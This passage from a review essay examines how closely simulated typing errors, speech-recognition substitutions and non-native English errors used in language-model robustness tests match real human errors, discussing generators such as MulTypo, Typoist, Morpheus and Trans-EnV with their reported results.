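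Substitutions that matched one group of learners well would still not match every group. *RILEC* (2026), a corpus of errors that Russian speakers carry over into English, has a category for pairs of English words that learners confuse because one Russian word covers both. The pairs in Dahlmeier and Ng depend on Chinese in the same way. A learner's first language also influences the choice between words that are both correct. *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice* (2018) compared Reddit users from different countries and found that Spanish speakers clearly preferred *plantation*, which resembles Spanish *plantación*, while German speakers more often wrote *grove*. A French speaker wrote *rapid check*, probably because of French *rapide*. A program could well replace *quick* with *rapid* too, but it would do so whatever the writer's first language.

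Nearest-neighbour substitution sometimes replaces a word with another form of the same word, which happens to resemble a mistake language learners make. In the sample from Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 23 of the 150 nearest neighbours were plurals, other inflections or derived words. Learners write *tensions* for *tension* and *bored* for *boring*, and such errors are common in all four learner corpora that Bryant and colleagues classified. A tester who filters out inflected neighbours to keep the text grammatical removes some of the most realistic errors the method produces.

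Masked language models have the same problem. As Dahlmeier and Ng point out, the words that learners confuse are interchangeable in their first language but not in the English sentence, and a masked model ranks candidates by how well they fit the English sentence. For the gap in *I like to … movies*, it would rank *watch* and *see* near the top and *look*, the word the learner wrote, far down.

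## How closely do simulated typing and spelling errors match real ones?

Most robustness tests change individual letters rather than whole words. The programs they use range from a few lines of code that treat all letters alike to a simulation of a typist's eyes and fingers. The more detailed programs produce errors that look more human, but few researchers have checked whether they produce each kind of error as often as people do.

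### Random letters

The simplest programs insert, delete, replace or swap letters at random. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) used two of these edits, which they described as rough approximations to typos. One goes through each word from left to right and swaps neighbouring characters with a probability of 10%. The other gives each character a 10% chance of being replaced by another, which may be a digit or punctuation mark.

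Swapping adjacent characters turned *menu* into *mneu* and *when* into *whne*, much as a hurried typist might. It also turned a price of $10.74 into $1.074, which no reader could correct without more information. Replacing characters produced errors that look less like human ones, such as *whe3* for *when* and *shzw* for *show*. The paper estimates that a 10% replacement rate puts a typo in every second word.

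Random edits resemble most real misspellings in being a single edit away from the intended word, but they don't reflect which letters people get wrong, where in the word, or what they type instead. This matters most for models that have been trained on some kind of noise. Heigold and colleagues trained a program that labels words with their grammatical categories. When they trained it on clean text, its accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% on all the noise types. Training it on swapped letters raised its accuracy on words with scrambled middles by about ten points, but slightly lowered it on words with randomly replaced letters. Current language models are trained on text containing many real typos, so their scores on random replacements may similarly misrepresent how well they handle real errors.

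### Neighbouring keys, similar spellings and sounds

A person is very unlikely to misspell *robust* as *zobust*, as Li, Rei and Specia (2021), in *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, point out. They use three more selective edits, shown here on one of their sentences, *a pink flower is starting to bloom*:

- A word of similar spelling replaces the original: *a pink flower is staring to loom*.
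- A word of the same sound replaces the original: *a pink flour is starting to bloom*.
- A letter changes to one on a neighbouring key: *a pink flower is starring to bloom*.

The first two edits always produce real words, which random letter edits rarely do. This is an improvement because many human misspellings are real words too. But a program that accepts any similarly spelled word is as likely to write *loom* for *bloom* as *seat* for *sat*. The sound-based edit looks words up in a pronouncing dictionary, so it can produce real words such as *flour* but not nonwords such as *nerse*, which are the other common kind of phonetic misspelling. The mixture is also artificial, because Li and colleagues chose among the three edits with equal probability and never altered words of one or two letters.

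Even the neighbouring-key rule, the most popular of the three, does not describe written errors well. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (Ubrangala, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is a Microsoft study of spelling correction for the search box of an online software shop. It uses about 350,000 corrections from the code-sharing site GitHub, about 40,000 misspellings from Twitter, and typos from the shop's own records. When GitHub users typed a wrong letter for *o*, many distant keys were more likely than the keys beside it. Some of these errors come from how the word sounds, as in *farward* for *forward*. Letters also went missing more often towards the ends of words.

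Ubrangala and colleagues trained the same small neural network on different kinds of synthetic typos and tested it on 3,303 misspelled searches by real users. The task was to find the product the user wanted.

| Typos used in training | Correct products found |
|---|---|
| Random letters | 62.4% |
| Neighbouring keys only | 62.3% |
| Frequencies from one set of recorded typos (three versions) | 64.0% to 65.1% |
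| Frequencies from the recorded sets combined | 65.6% |

Limiting wrong letters to neighbouring keys made a negligible difference of about four searches. Using recorded frequencies instead of random letters improved the result by 55 to 89 searches, depending on the source. When the program discarded repeated typos, so that common errors no longer outnumbered rare ones, accuracy was 63.9%, slightly below all three single-source versions. This suggests that frequencies matter, but only modestly. These results concern typos used for training, however, and a spelling corrector can learn a lot from crude typos that would still be poor evidence of how a model copes with real ones.

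### Recorded misspellings

A program can also look up each word in a table of recorded misspellings, so that every substitution is something a person once wrote. KaziText, another simulator, generates errors but estimates their rates from corpora, much as the Microsoft team did.

Lookup tables also have gaps, since a word that nobody in the source misspelled is never altered. Unless the table gives counts, rare misspellings appear as often as common ones. Tables built from Wikipedia's edit history leave out mistakes that no editor fixed, and they include some edits that didn't correct typos. Zhao and colleagues used one such table, WikiTypos, and note that some of its entries replace a word with another that has a different meaning.

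### Words that a speech recogniser confuses

Word substitutions can be realistic if they imitate a known source of error. Voleti, Liss and Berisha (2018), in *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings*, built a simulator of the mistakes that speech recognisers make. A recogniser combines a model of sounds with a model of which words are likely, so it tends to confuse words that are close in both respects. The simulator therefore gives each possible replacement wⱼ for a word wᵢ the probability

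P(wⱼ | wᵢ) = α · exp(−dᵢⱼ / σ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two words, σ controls how fast the probability falls with distance, and α makes the probabilities add up to one.

In principle, the distance between two words combines sound and meaning. Calculating both for every pair would take too long, so the program uses them one after the other. It first finds the 1,000 words whose GloVe embeddings are most similar to the original word's. It then measures each one's distance from the original by sound alone, counting the pronunciation features that would have to change, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. It drops words beyond a set distance and draws a replacement from the rest.

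With 30% of words replaced, *A white cat looking out of a window* became *A white cat letting out of a window*, and *I have had the same problem* became *Eyes have had the same progress*. Nearest-neighbour substitution would hardly ever replace *I* with *Eyes*. *Progress* for *problem* is less convincing, and the formula may explain why. Voleti and colleagues set σ to the average sound distance among the candidates because this gave reasonable results. If three candidates are 2, 10 and 18 features away, the average is 10, so σ² is 100 and the probabilities are 36%, 33% and 31%. If the program counts whole features, as the paper describes, the closest-sounding word is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the others, and the choice depends mostly on which words the cut-off allows.

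The simulator also never adds or drops words, although real recognisers do, and it selects replacements without using the rest of the sentence. At the 30% rate, all the tested methods of representing sentences as lists of numbers lost between a quarter and a third of their correlation with human similarity judgements. These losses were measured only on simulated errors, so they don't show how much correlation would be lost on a real recogniser's transcripts.

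### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo, the generator by Zhao and colleagues, combines several findings about typing in one procedure:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen noise rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. It passes over one-letter words, numbers, and any word that contains a number word, such as *millionaire*.
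3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between.
4. It picks the type of edit: an extra letter with a probability of 15.25%, or a wrong letter, a missing letter or a swap with 28.25% each.
5. It applies the edit according to the keyboard. Wrong and extra letters come from the keys immediately to the left and right in the same row, and swaps involve only letters that a touch typist would hit with different hands.
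6. It rejects edits that undo an earlier one, halves the chance of picking the same word again, and repeats the process until it has made enough typos.

In *The nurse saw three patients on Tuesday*, the word *three* is protected. For each of the other six words, the program divides the square root of the word's length by the sum of all six square roots, which is 12.59.

| Word | Letters | Square root | Probability of the first typo |
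|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 1.73 | 13.8% |
| nurse | 5 | 2.24 | 17.8% |
| saw | 3 | 1.73 | 13.8% |
| three | 5 | – | 0% |
| patients | 8 | 2.83 | 22.5% |
| on | 2 | 1.41 | 11.2% |
| Tuesday | 7 | 2.65 | 21.0% |

At a noise rate of 10% the sentence gets one typo, and at 70% it gets five. The weights of the six letters after the *T* in *Tuesday* rise from 0.10 to 0.20 in steps of 0.02 and add up to 0.90. The *s* has a weight of 0.14, so its probability is 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%. Only *a* or *d* can replace it. If both are equally likely, the probability that the first typo is *Tueaday* is 0.210 × 0.156 × 0.2825 × 0.5, or about 0.5%.

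Each rule has some evidence behind it, but the details don't always match records of real errors. Under the square-root rule, an eleven-letter word is 1.35 times as likely to get a typo as a six-letter word. If every keystroke had the same small risk of error, the ratio would be about 1.8. In the exam essays that Flor and colleagues annotated, writers with middling scores misspelled eleven-letter words more than four times as often as six-letter words, though many of those errors came from poor spelling rather than poor typing.

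The rules also exclude some common errors. MulTypo never picks a word's first letter for an error, although 15% of the misspellings in Kukich's telephone conversations had a wrong first letter. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist hits them with different hands, so it can produce *teh* but not *Tuseday*, where *e* and *s* are typed with the same hand. It also cannot replace a letter with one from the row above or below.

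### How readers and models responded to MulTypo

English readers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences natural when MulTypo generated the typos, against 4.8 for random edits. The gap was widest in Armenian (10.2 against 4.9) and narrow in Tamil (6.1 against 5.1), while in Arabic random edits scored slightly higher (6.6 against 6.0). Zhao and colleagues suggest that MulTypo may not capture every language's properties equally well.

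The instructions probably helped MulTypo. Readers were told that natural typos resemble mistakes made on a physical keyboard, with adjacent-key errors as an example. Readers who followed this hint would have looked for a feature that MulTypo has and the random edits lack. They rejected a third of MulTypo's English sentences, but they saw no real typos for comparison and might have rejected some of those too.

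Zhao and colleagues (Appendix D) compare how random edits and MulTypo's typos affect a language model, Qwen3-4B, at noise rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The model scored lower with random edits. The difference was statistically significant at all three rates for reading comprehension and arithmetic, but only at 70% for translation. It was not significant at any rate for general-knowledge questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the model handles MulTypo's errors better because its training data contains similar ones.

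If familiarity is the reason, recorded human typos should also do little harm. A second experiment tested Gemma 3 4B in four languages and included typos from WikiTypos. The table gives the scores for arithmetic and reading comprehension.

| Task and noise rate | Random edits | Recorded typos | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Arithmetic, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
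| Arithmetic, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading, 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading, 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading, 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the three across five tasks and three noise rates. MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of the 15 comparisons and fell between the others in only two, although they write that its effect generally lies between theirs. Recorded typos did more harm than MulTypo in 13 of the 15. On this evidence, MulTypo makes the model look more robust to people's real errors than it is.

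Two things weaken that conclusion. Some of the Wikipedia edits change a word's meaning, which makes them harder than ordinary typos. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two methods did not, they would have altered some of the arithmetic problems themselves. The familiarity explanation still looks doubtful, at least at high noise rates.

### Japanese and Korean

MulTypo treats each keystroke as adding one visible letter, but people don't type Japanese that way. They usually enter the sounds of a word in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor (IME) converts them to Japanese script. Many words sound the same, so the software can choose a real word that the typist didn't intend. For example, *sanka* may come out as "participation" or "oxidation". A typo can also disrupt the conversion. Typing *sanak* instead of *sanka* produces two unrelated Chinese characters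 followed by a stray *k*.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulate errors in typing Japanese. Their program spells out the Japanese text in Latin letters, swaps or replaces some of them, and converts the result back. Of the three other edits, one replaces words with others that sound the same, taken from prepared lists, another partly converts English words as if the typist had left Japanese input on, and the third replaces Latin letters and digits with the wide versions used in Japanese text. They tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions, 128 from each of three benchmarks. They altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in the question and none in the answers.

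| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Swapped letters | 56.2% |
| Wrong letter | 54.2% |
| Wrong word of the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed with Japanese input on | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits | 61.0% |

The wrong words made a difference of only about one or two questions per model. In one question, about which Nintendo console has an eight-button controller, the program replaced "currently" with "original sin" because both are pronounced *genzai*. The rest of the question still gave the model enough to answer it. But the program can't replace words in a question that has none from the lists, and the last two edits change only Latin letters or digits, so some of the effects may be small because some questions hardly changed.

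The most harmful errors in the study may be the ones least likely to remain in a real message. A typist who sees a meaningless string on the screen will often retype it, whereas a wrong word with the same sound is easy to miss. Mibayashi and Ohshima did not compare their errors with recorded ones. Their program also replaces a consonant with any other consonant, regardless of where the keys are. For example, it turned *tango* ("word") into *hango*, although *t* and *h* are not adjacent on the keyboard.

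Lee and Lee compared their five types of synthetic Korean typo with real errors by sorting 729,755 recorded errors from keyboard and voice input into those types, and 96.2% fitted. One type drops a syllable's final consonant, which can leave another correct syllable, as when 감 (*gam*) becomes 가 (*ga*). Another swaps letters inside a syllable, which breaks it into loose parts. They tested models on 35,030 exam questions, applying each type at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables or, for missing spaces, of the spaces. The table shows each type's share of the keyboard errors alongside the average accuracy of EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, the model that swapped letters harmed most. It answered 47.2% of the questions correctly when they had no added typos.

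| Error | Share of recorded keyboard errors | Accuracy with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Wrong letter | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| Missing final consonant | 19.6% | 43.3% |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| Swapped letters | 3.9% | 41.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several types. The model lost the fewest points on the most common type and the most on the rarest. Its average loss was 3.1 points if all five types count equally, but about 2.3, a quarter less, if they are weighted by their recorded shares. This is a rough calculation, since a given rate means something different for spaces than for syllables, but it shows how a simulator with realistic errors can still exaggerate the damage by mixing them in the wrong proportions. It is also fairly easy to cover 96.2% of errors with categories as broad as "wrong letter",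 which don't specify which letter people type. Lee and Lee acknowledge that their typos may not match the distribution of real ones.

### Comparisons with logged typing

The designer of a simulator that matches real error frequencies first has to decide which errors to count. Baba and Suzuki (2012) logged people's keystrokes for *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, capturing both the errors typists fixed and those they left in. The two groups contained clearly different types of error, and the types also differed between languages. A chatbot normally receives only the errors left in, so a simulator that reproduces every typing error would test it on the wrong mixture.

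The most detailed comparison with logged typing comes from research on phone keyboards. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents Typoist, a program that simulates a typist's gaze, finger movements and memory. Errors arise from imprecise movements, forgotten letters and overlooked typos. For example, the probability of skipping a letter is 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the time since the typist last checked the text and k sets how forgetful the typist is. The simulated typist can also notice and delete errors.

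Shi and colleagues adjusted such settings for each group of users and compared the results with recorded typing. Each cell in the table gives the human error rate followed by Typoist's, both in per cent. The first three groups could not correct their errors, but the last two could, so the figures for those two describe the errors left in the text.

| Typists | Extra letter | Missing letter | Wrong letter | Swapped letters |
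|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 young adults | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 3.47 / 2.50 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease | 6.63 / 2.75 | 1.13 / 2.24 | 12.38 / 12.90 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| 15 people aged 67 to 89 | 4.60 / 0.48 | 10.80 / 10.12 | 5.80 / 4.82 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| Phone users, 5,140 samples | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 1.78 / 6.38 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
| Phone users with autocorrection, 148 samples | 1.06 / 0.08 | 1.01 / 0.31 | 1.58 / 2.28 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

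Typoist matches the young adults' error rates well, although the paper slightly overstates the match. The paper reports that all four simulated rates are within one standard deviation of the human average, but the rate for extra letters differs by 0.11, and the standard deviation is 0.08. Typoist also reproduces older users' tendency to leave letters out. It greatly underestimates extra letters among older users and people with Parkinson's disease, who probably tap twice by accident more often than in the simulation.

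The fourth row matters most for robustness tests because it describes the errors that ordinary phone users left in their text. Typoist produced more than three times as many wrong letters as these users did, and almost no extra or missing letters. Shi and colleagues had fitted Typoist's settings to this group's typing speed, overall error rates and use of the backspace key. A simulator can therefore match how often people make and correct errors but still produce the wrong mix of errors.

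These records also cast doubt on MulTypo's mix of errors. Swaps make up over 28% of its edits, but only about 2% of the errors that the phone users left in their text and 3.9% of the Korean keyboard errors. Some difference is expected, because MulTypo simulates a physical keyboard, where one hand can easily type ahead of the other. But extra letters, MulTypo's rarest edit, were the most common error among the expert typists in Grudin's study, who also used physical keyboards.

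## How closely does simulated non-native English match the real thing?

Learners' errors are harder to imitate than typing errors because they depend on the grammar of each sentence and on the writer's first language and skill. Researchers have tried four methods: changing the forms of words, copying error types from a learner corpus, applying grammar rules for particular groups of learners, and asking a language model to write like a learner. All four can produce sentences that a learner might write. However, the papers that introduced them did not test models on comparable text by real learners, and some imitations remove information that a model needs for its task.

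### Changing the forms of words

Many learners confuse the forms of English words, as in *he go* or *two dog*. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, built an adversarial attack around this habit. Their program, Morpheus, goes through a sentence word by word:

1. If the word is a noun, verb or adjective, Morpheus lists its other forms, such as *returns*, *returned* and *returning* for *return*.
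2. It tries each form in the sentence and measures how much it increases the tested model's error.
3. It keeps the most harmful form and moves on to the next word.
4. It stops as soon as the model fails completely. If it reaches the end of the sentence first, it repeats the search in the opposite direction.

In one example, Morpheus changed *When is the suspended team scheduled to return?* to *When are the suspended team schedule to returned?* A question-answering model answered "2018" to the original but found no answer to the altered version. In another, Morpheus changed *struck* to *strikes* and *Fox News* to *Foxes News* in a sentence about an air raid in Syria. The French translation was about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo.

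A learner of English may well write *schedule* for *scheduled*, but is unlikely to write *Foxes News* for *Fox News*. Tan and colleagues therefore had people judge who could have written 130 altered questions and 130 altered news sentences, all of which had made a model's output much worse. Three people rated each sentence. The table gives the percentage of ratings for each answer, from native speakers of American English and from a group open to other speakers too.

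| Possible writer | Questions, US native raters | News, US native raters | Questions, unrestricted raters | News, unrestricted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 11.6 | 25.6 | 22.8 | 32.6 |
| Experienced non-native speaker | 42.8 | 42.3 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| Beginner | 31.8 | 23.3 | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| No human | 13.8 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The native raters chose "no human" about twice as often as the unrestricted group. Tan and colleagues suspect that non-native speakers are more forgiving because they know such errors from their own surroundings. Changes from *is* or *are* to *am* or *been* accounted for 48% of the implausible sentences, so banning those changes would make Morpheus's output look considerably more human. But the raters saw no real learner sentences for comparison, and their judgment that a learner could have written a sentence doesn't show that learners often write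 such sentences.

Morpheus also covers only a small part of learners' errors. In the four learner corpora that Bryant and colleagues classified, errors in verb tense, verb form, verb agreement and noun number together made up 14% to 22% of the corrections. Morpheus does not change articles, prepositions or spelling.

Tan and colleagues also tested a simple edit that gave every noun, verb and adjective a random form. On answerable questions from the SQuAD benchmark, it lowered the F1 score of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, from 88.5 to 84.9, whereas Morpheus lowered it to 69.5. Most of the damage from Morpheus therefore came from its search for harmful forms rather than from wrong forms as such. Random forms did much more harm in translation, where they lowered one model's BLEU score from 43.2 to 30.4, while Morpheus lowered it to 20.6. Part of this loss may come from the scoring. If the edit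 turns *a target* into *a targets*, a translation that uses the plural follows the text but matches the reference translation less well.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds errors that fool a particular model rather than those learners make, and that some of its examples are unrealistic.

### Errors copied from a learner corpus

A program can imitate learners' errors more closely by counting them first. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) took eight common error types from NUCLE, the corpus of student essays from Singapore. For each type they drew up a confusion set, a list of items that can replace one another. The set for articles contains *a*, *an*, *the* and no article, so the program can also drop or add an article. Other sets cover prepositions, linking words, singular and plural nouns, verb agreement,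 verb forms, word choice and the position of adverbs.

For articles, prepositions and linking words, the program chooses replacements in proportion to how often students made each error in NUCLE. If the students had left out a necessary *the* 60 times and written *a* instead 40 times, the program would drop *the* in 60% of such errors and write *a* in 40%. It has no such counts for the other types of error. It treats all forms of a verb as equally likely, and for word choice it picks one of ten synonyms from WordNet.

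The synonyms poorly match the errors in NUCLE, a corpus of learner English. Dahlmeier and Ng linked far fewer of its wrong word combinations to WordNet synonyms than to words that share a Chinese translation.

Yin and colleagues inserted the errors in two ways. In the first, they sampled error types at NUCLE's frequencies and placed them at random wherever the grammar allowed. In the second, they searched for errors that would change the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each method turned into wrong ones. The search figures are for the simplest of three search methods. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on ten times as much text.

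| Task | BERT, sampled | BERT, searched | RoBERTa, sampled | RoBERTa, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3.7 | 31.3 | 3.0 | 20.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 6.6 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 20.7 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 2.3 | 25.4 | 1.9 | 19.8 |
| Is a film review positive? | 4.7 | 33.5 | 3.5 | 31.1 |

The searched errors did roughly four to eleven times as much harm as the sampled errors, although they changed only about 7% to 10% of the words, compared with 12.5% to 14.5% for the sampled errors. The sampled errors are the better imitation, but they are still too frequent. About 6% of the words in NUCLE's sentences contain an error, less than half the rate in the test, so even the small losses in the "sampled" columns may overstate the harm the students' errors would do.

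The searches also used word choice, the least realistic error type, most often. Across three of the tasks, it made up 39% to 50% of the errors in successful attacks on the two models, partly because it offers ten candidates, while a noun can only switch between singular and plural. One attack on BERT or a similar model changed *compared with* to *liken with*, *week* to *workweek* and *June 15* to *Junes 15*. Learners do confuse singular and plural, but there is little reason to think they do so with the names of months.

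A more recent test used far fewer errors. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) introduced one error into each sentence of speeches from the European Parliament, changing an article, a preposition or the number of a noun. They used statistics from a grammar-correction competition to choose the wrong English articles and prepositions. One error per sentence is close to the rate in NUCLE, where a sentence of average length has about 1.2 wrong words.

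Issam and colleagues scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human judgements of quality. For one model translating English into Spanish, a wrong preposition lowered the score from 75.99 to 74.63. Most losses were around one point, and the smallest was 0.66. After they trained this model's input side on sentences with wrong articles, such errors lowered its score by only 0.03 points. But the same error generator produced the training and test errors, so the gain may be smaller on article errors that learners actually make.

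### Rules for a first language and a level

NUCLE's writers were university students in one country, and other learners, such as Brazilian beginners, make different errors. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) rewrites benchmark questions in the English of 20 groups of learners, covering ten first languages at two levels of skill. These are levels A (basic) and B (intermediate) of the Common European Framework, a standard scale for language learners. The system also imitates 18 regional dialects.

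A question goes through three stages:

1. A language model replaces difficult words with easier ones, until at most 15% of the words are above the learner's level. The system discards questions that it cannot simplify enough.
2. The model applies the group's typical features in random order. For each feature, a written guideline explains how to tell whether it fits the sentence and how to apply it.
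3. After each change, a second language model checks that the meaning is still the same. If not, the system undoes the change.

The features for a level come from a catalogue of 1,222 things that learners can do in English at each stage. To imitate a beginner, the system removes constructions that only more advanced learners use. The features for a first language come from essays in three learner corpora. Lee and colleagues ran an automatic grammar checker over the essays and kept the error types significantly associated with one first language at a given level, about ten for each combination of language and level.

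The rules are therefore based on errors in real learners' writing, but only those that a grammar checker can detect. Two of the corpora lacked skill levels, so a language model estimated them. In a separate test, the model had put 77% of texts at the right level.

In one example, the system made plural nouns singular and dropped prepositions in a school maths problem, so *Joe has twice as many cars as Robert* became *Joe has twice many car Robert*. Most readers can still guess the meaning. The system deleted every *as* in the problem, though, while a learner would probably get some of them right. It also put three errors into an eight-word sentence, whereas even the beginners whose errors Flachs and colleagues counted made only about one every six or seven words.

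Three annotators checked 150 rewrites from six language models. They accepted 132 as following the guidelines and keeping the meaning, including 23 of the 25 from the model that produced the final benchmarks. They did not judge whether a learner would write such sentences. In a separate check of the program that compares meanings, only 83.6% of the changes it approved preserved the meaning.

These figures are for single changes, but the system usually makes about two per question. If each change had an independent 83.6% chance of preserving the meaning, about 70% of questions would keep their meaning after two changes. The annotators' 23 out of 25 would imply about 85%, but that sample is very small.

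Lee and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, but did not test every model on every benchmark. The simulated learner English lowered scores by up to 46.3 points, and the dialects lowered them by up to 12.5. On average, the learner English lowered scores by 22.6 points on benchmarks that require reasoning and by 10.9 points on those that mainly test knowledge.

The largest losses occurred on WinoGrande, where a model has to choose which of two words fits a gap. Scores on the clean text ranged from 70.5% to 91.1%. At both levels of simulated learner English, all seven models averaged below the 50% expected from random guessing. Difficult grammar alone can't easily explain this. The rewriting may have damaged the link between the sentence and the two options, or the models may have failed to give a usable answer.

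The results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, are similarly odd. The seven models scored between 91.1% and 96.4% on clean text, but six of them fell to between 74.9% and 76.7% on simulated beginner English. The most likely reason such different models scored nearly the same is that about a quarter of the problems no longer contain the information needed to solve them.

### Learner rules and typos together

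In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation on LLM Performance*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking people whether the altered prompts still contained the necessary information. They used Trans-EnV's rules for beginners from eight first-language backgrounds and added typos with MulTypo at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. They tested four models on clean text, learner English, text with typos, and text with both. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K with the rules for Arabic speakers and a typo rate of 70%.

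| Model | Clean | Arabic rules | Typos | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 69.6 | 88.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 37.2 |

The two large models lost 6 or 7 points to typos, while the two small ones lost 19. With the Arabic rules this advantage disappeared, and all four models lost between 22 and 27 points. This is what we would expect if the rules had made a large share of the problems unsolvable. More capable models should cope better with bad grammar, but no model can recover a number or a comparison that the text no longer contains.

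The ratings support this explanation. Two members of the research team compared 45 original prompts with eight rule-altered versions of each, 360 in all, and a third settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues counted a prompt's core content as intact if it kept both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task. Only 60.0% to 73.3% of the altered prompts met this standard, depending on the first language.

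GPT-5.2's loss of 25.1 points is smaller than the share of damaged prompts, so lost information could in principle explain the whole loss. How much it actually explains is unknown, because the ratings are averages over six benchmarks, only ten of the 45 originals were maths problems, and a model can sometimes guess what a damaged prompt meant. The raters also knew which text was the original and were judging their own team's material.

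Real learners also leave out necessary information, so a prompt with missing information can still be realistic. But if a learner's question omits how many cars Robert has, a tester can learn little about the model from a wrong answer. A fair test would have to separate incomplete questions from those that are clumsy but complete.

The differences between first languages also seem to come more from the rules than from the languages themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% with the French rules and 80.6% with the Japanese rules, but only 72.6% with the Spanish rules and 72.1% with the Portuguese rules, almost as low as with the Arabic rules. The low Spanish and Portuguese scores don't fit Lee and colleagues' suggestion that models do worse when the learner's first language is rare in their training data or very different from English.

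To compare the separate effects with the combined one, Liu and colleagues define an interaction score:

δ = (loss from learner rules + loss from typos) − loss from both together.

A score of zero means that the two losses simply add up. A positive score means that the combination does less harm than the sum, and a negative score that it does more. For GPT-5.2 in the table, the calculation is:

- loss from learner rules: 96.8 − 71.7 = 25.1 points
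- loss from typos: 96.8 − 91.0 = 5.8 points
- loss from both: 96.8 − 64.6 = 32.2 points
- δ = 25.1 + 5.8 − 32.2 = −1.3 points

The combined drop was therefore slightly larger than the sum of the separate drops. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 5.8 points in standard English and by 7.1 points in the simulated learner English. For Llama-3-8B, the combined drop was smaller than the sum, with δ = 22.4 + 18.8 − 39.7 = 1.5 points. The average δ on GSM8K over all models, languages and typo rates was close to zero.

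The gap between the combined drop and the sum of the separate drops was also small on most of the other benchmarks. The main exception was Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the combined drop was about 11 points smaller than the sum. A smaller combined drop is partly arithmetic, because a model can't lose the same question twice.

Which kind of noise did more harm also depended on the task. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, typos at the 70% rate did more harm than the learner rules for all four models. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 0.6 points with the rules and 19.2 with the typos, though it had lost 26 points on GSM8K with the Arabic rules. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares two responses, GPT-5.2 lost 6.4 points with the rules and 0.9 with the typos. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades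 conversations, GPT-5.2 lost more with the rules, and the other three models lost more with typos.

Scores on the last two benchmarks depend on the grading model. Its choices matched those of the human raters in 69 of 96 AlpacaFarm comparisons, and its MT-Bench grades correlated only moderately with theirs, at 0.44. Small score differences on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

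Liu and colleagues say that their prompts don't represent real learners' writing or particular language communities. They treat the rules as a controlled disturbance, which is a more modest use than Trans-EnV's designers intended.

### Asking a language model to write like a learner

Language models can also write learner English without a list of rules. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues had a model rephrase translation instructions as a beginner or intermediate learner might, then removed implausible results by hand (*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, 2025). For example, *Translate this from German to English* became *Make this text in English from German*.

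They also imitated spelling shaped by the sounds of a first language by asking a model how beginners who speak Arabic, Chinese, German, Polish or Spanish would spell the instruction by ear. The Polish version begins *Translejt de following lajn*. Polish writes the *y* sound as *j*, so *lajn* is a sensible Polish spelling of *line*, and *de* replaces *the* because Polish lacks the English *th* sound. Keyboard-based or random edits would produce this pattern only by chance. But Polish learners have usually seen a common word like *line* in print, and the paper gives no evidence of how often they spell it this way.

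A third method used research by Vivian Cook on the spelling of native and non-native writers. The program randomly omitted, added, replaced and swapped letters at the frequencies Cook reported. It confused *s* with *c* and *z*, dropped a silent final *e*, and made 60% of its vowel errors among *a*, *e* and *i*. Cook's research gives this method a firmer basis than the phonetic spellings, but at the highest intensity each character had a 40% chance of an error, which produced text like *Tranzlate dhiss*.

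Schmidtová and colleagues altered only the instruction, not the text to be translated. They tested six models on three language pairs and measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the instruction became less similar to the original.

| Change to the instruction | Correlation |
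|---|---|
| Random character errors | 0.77 |
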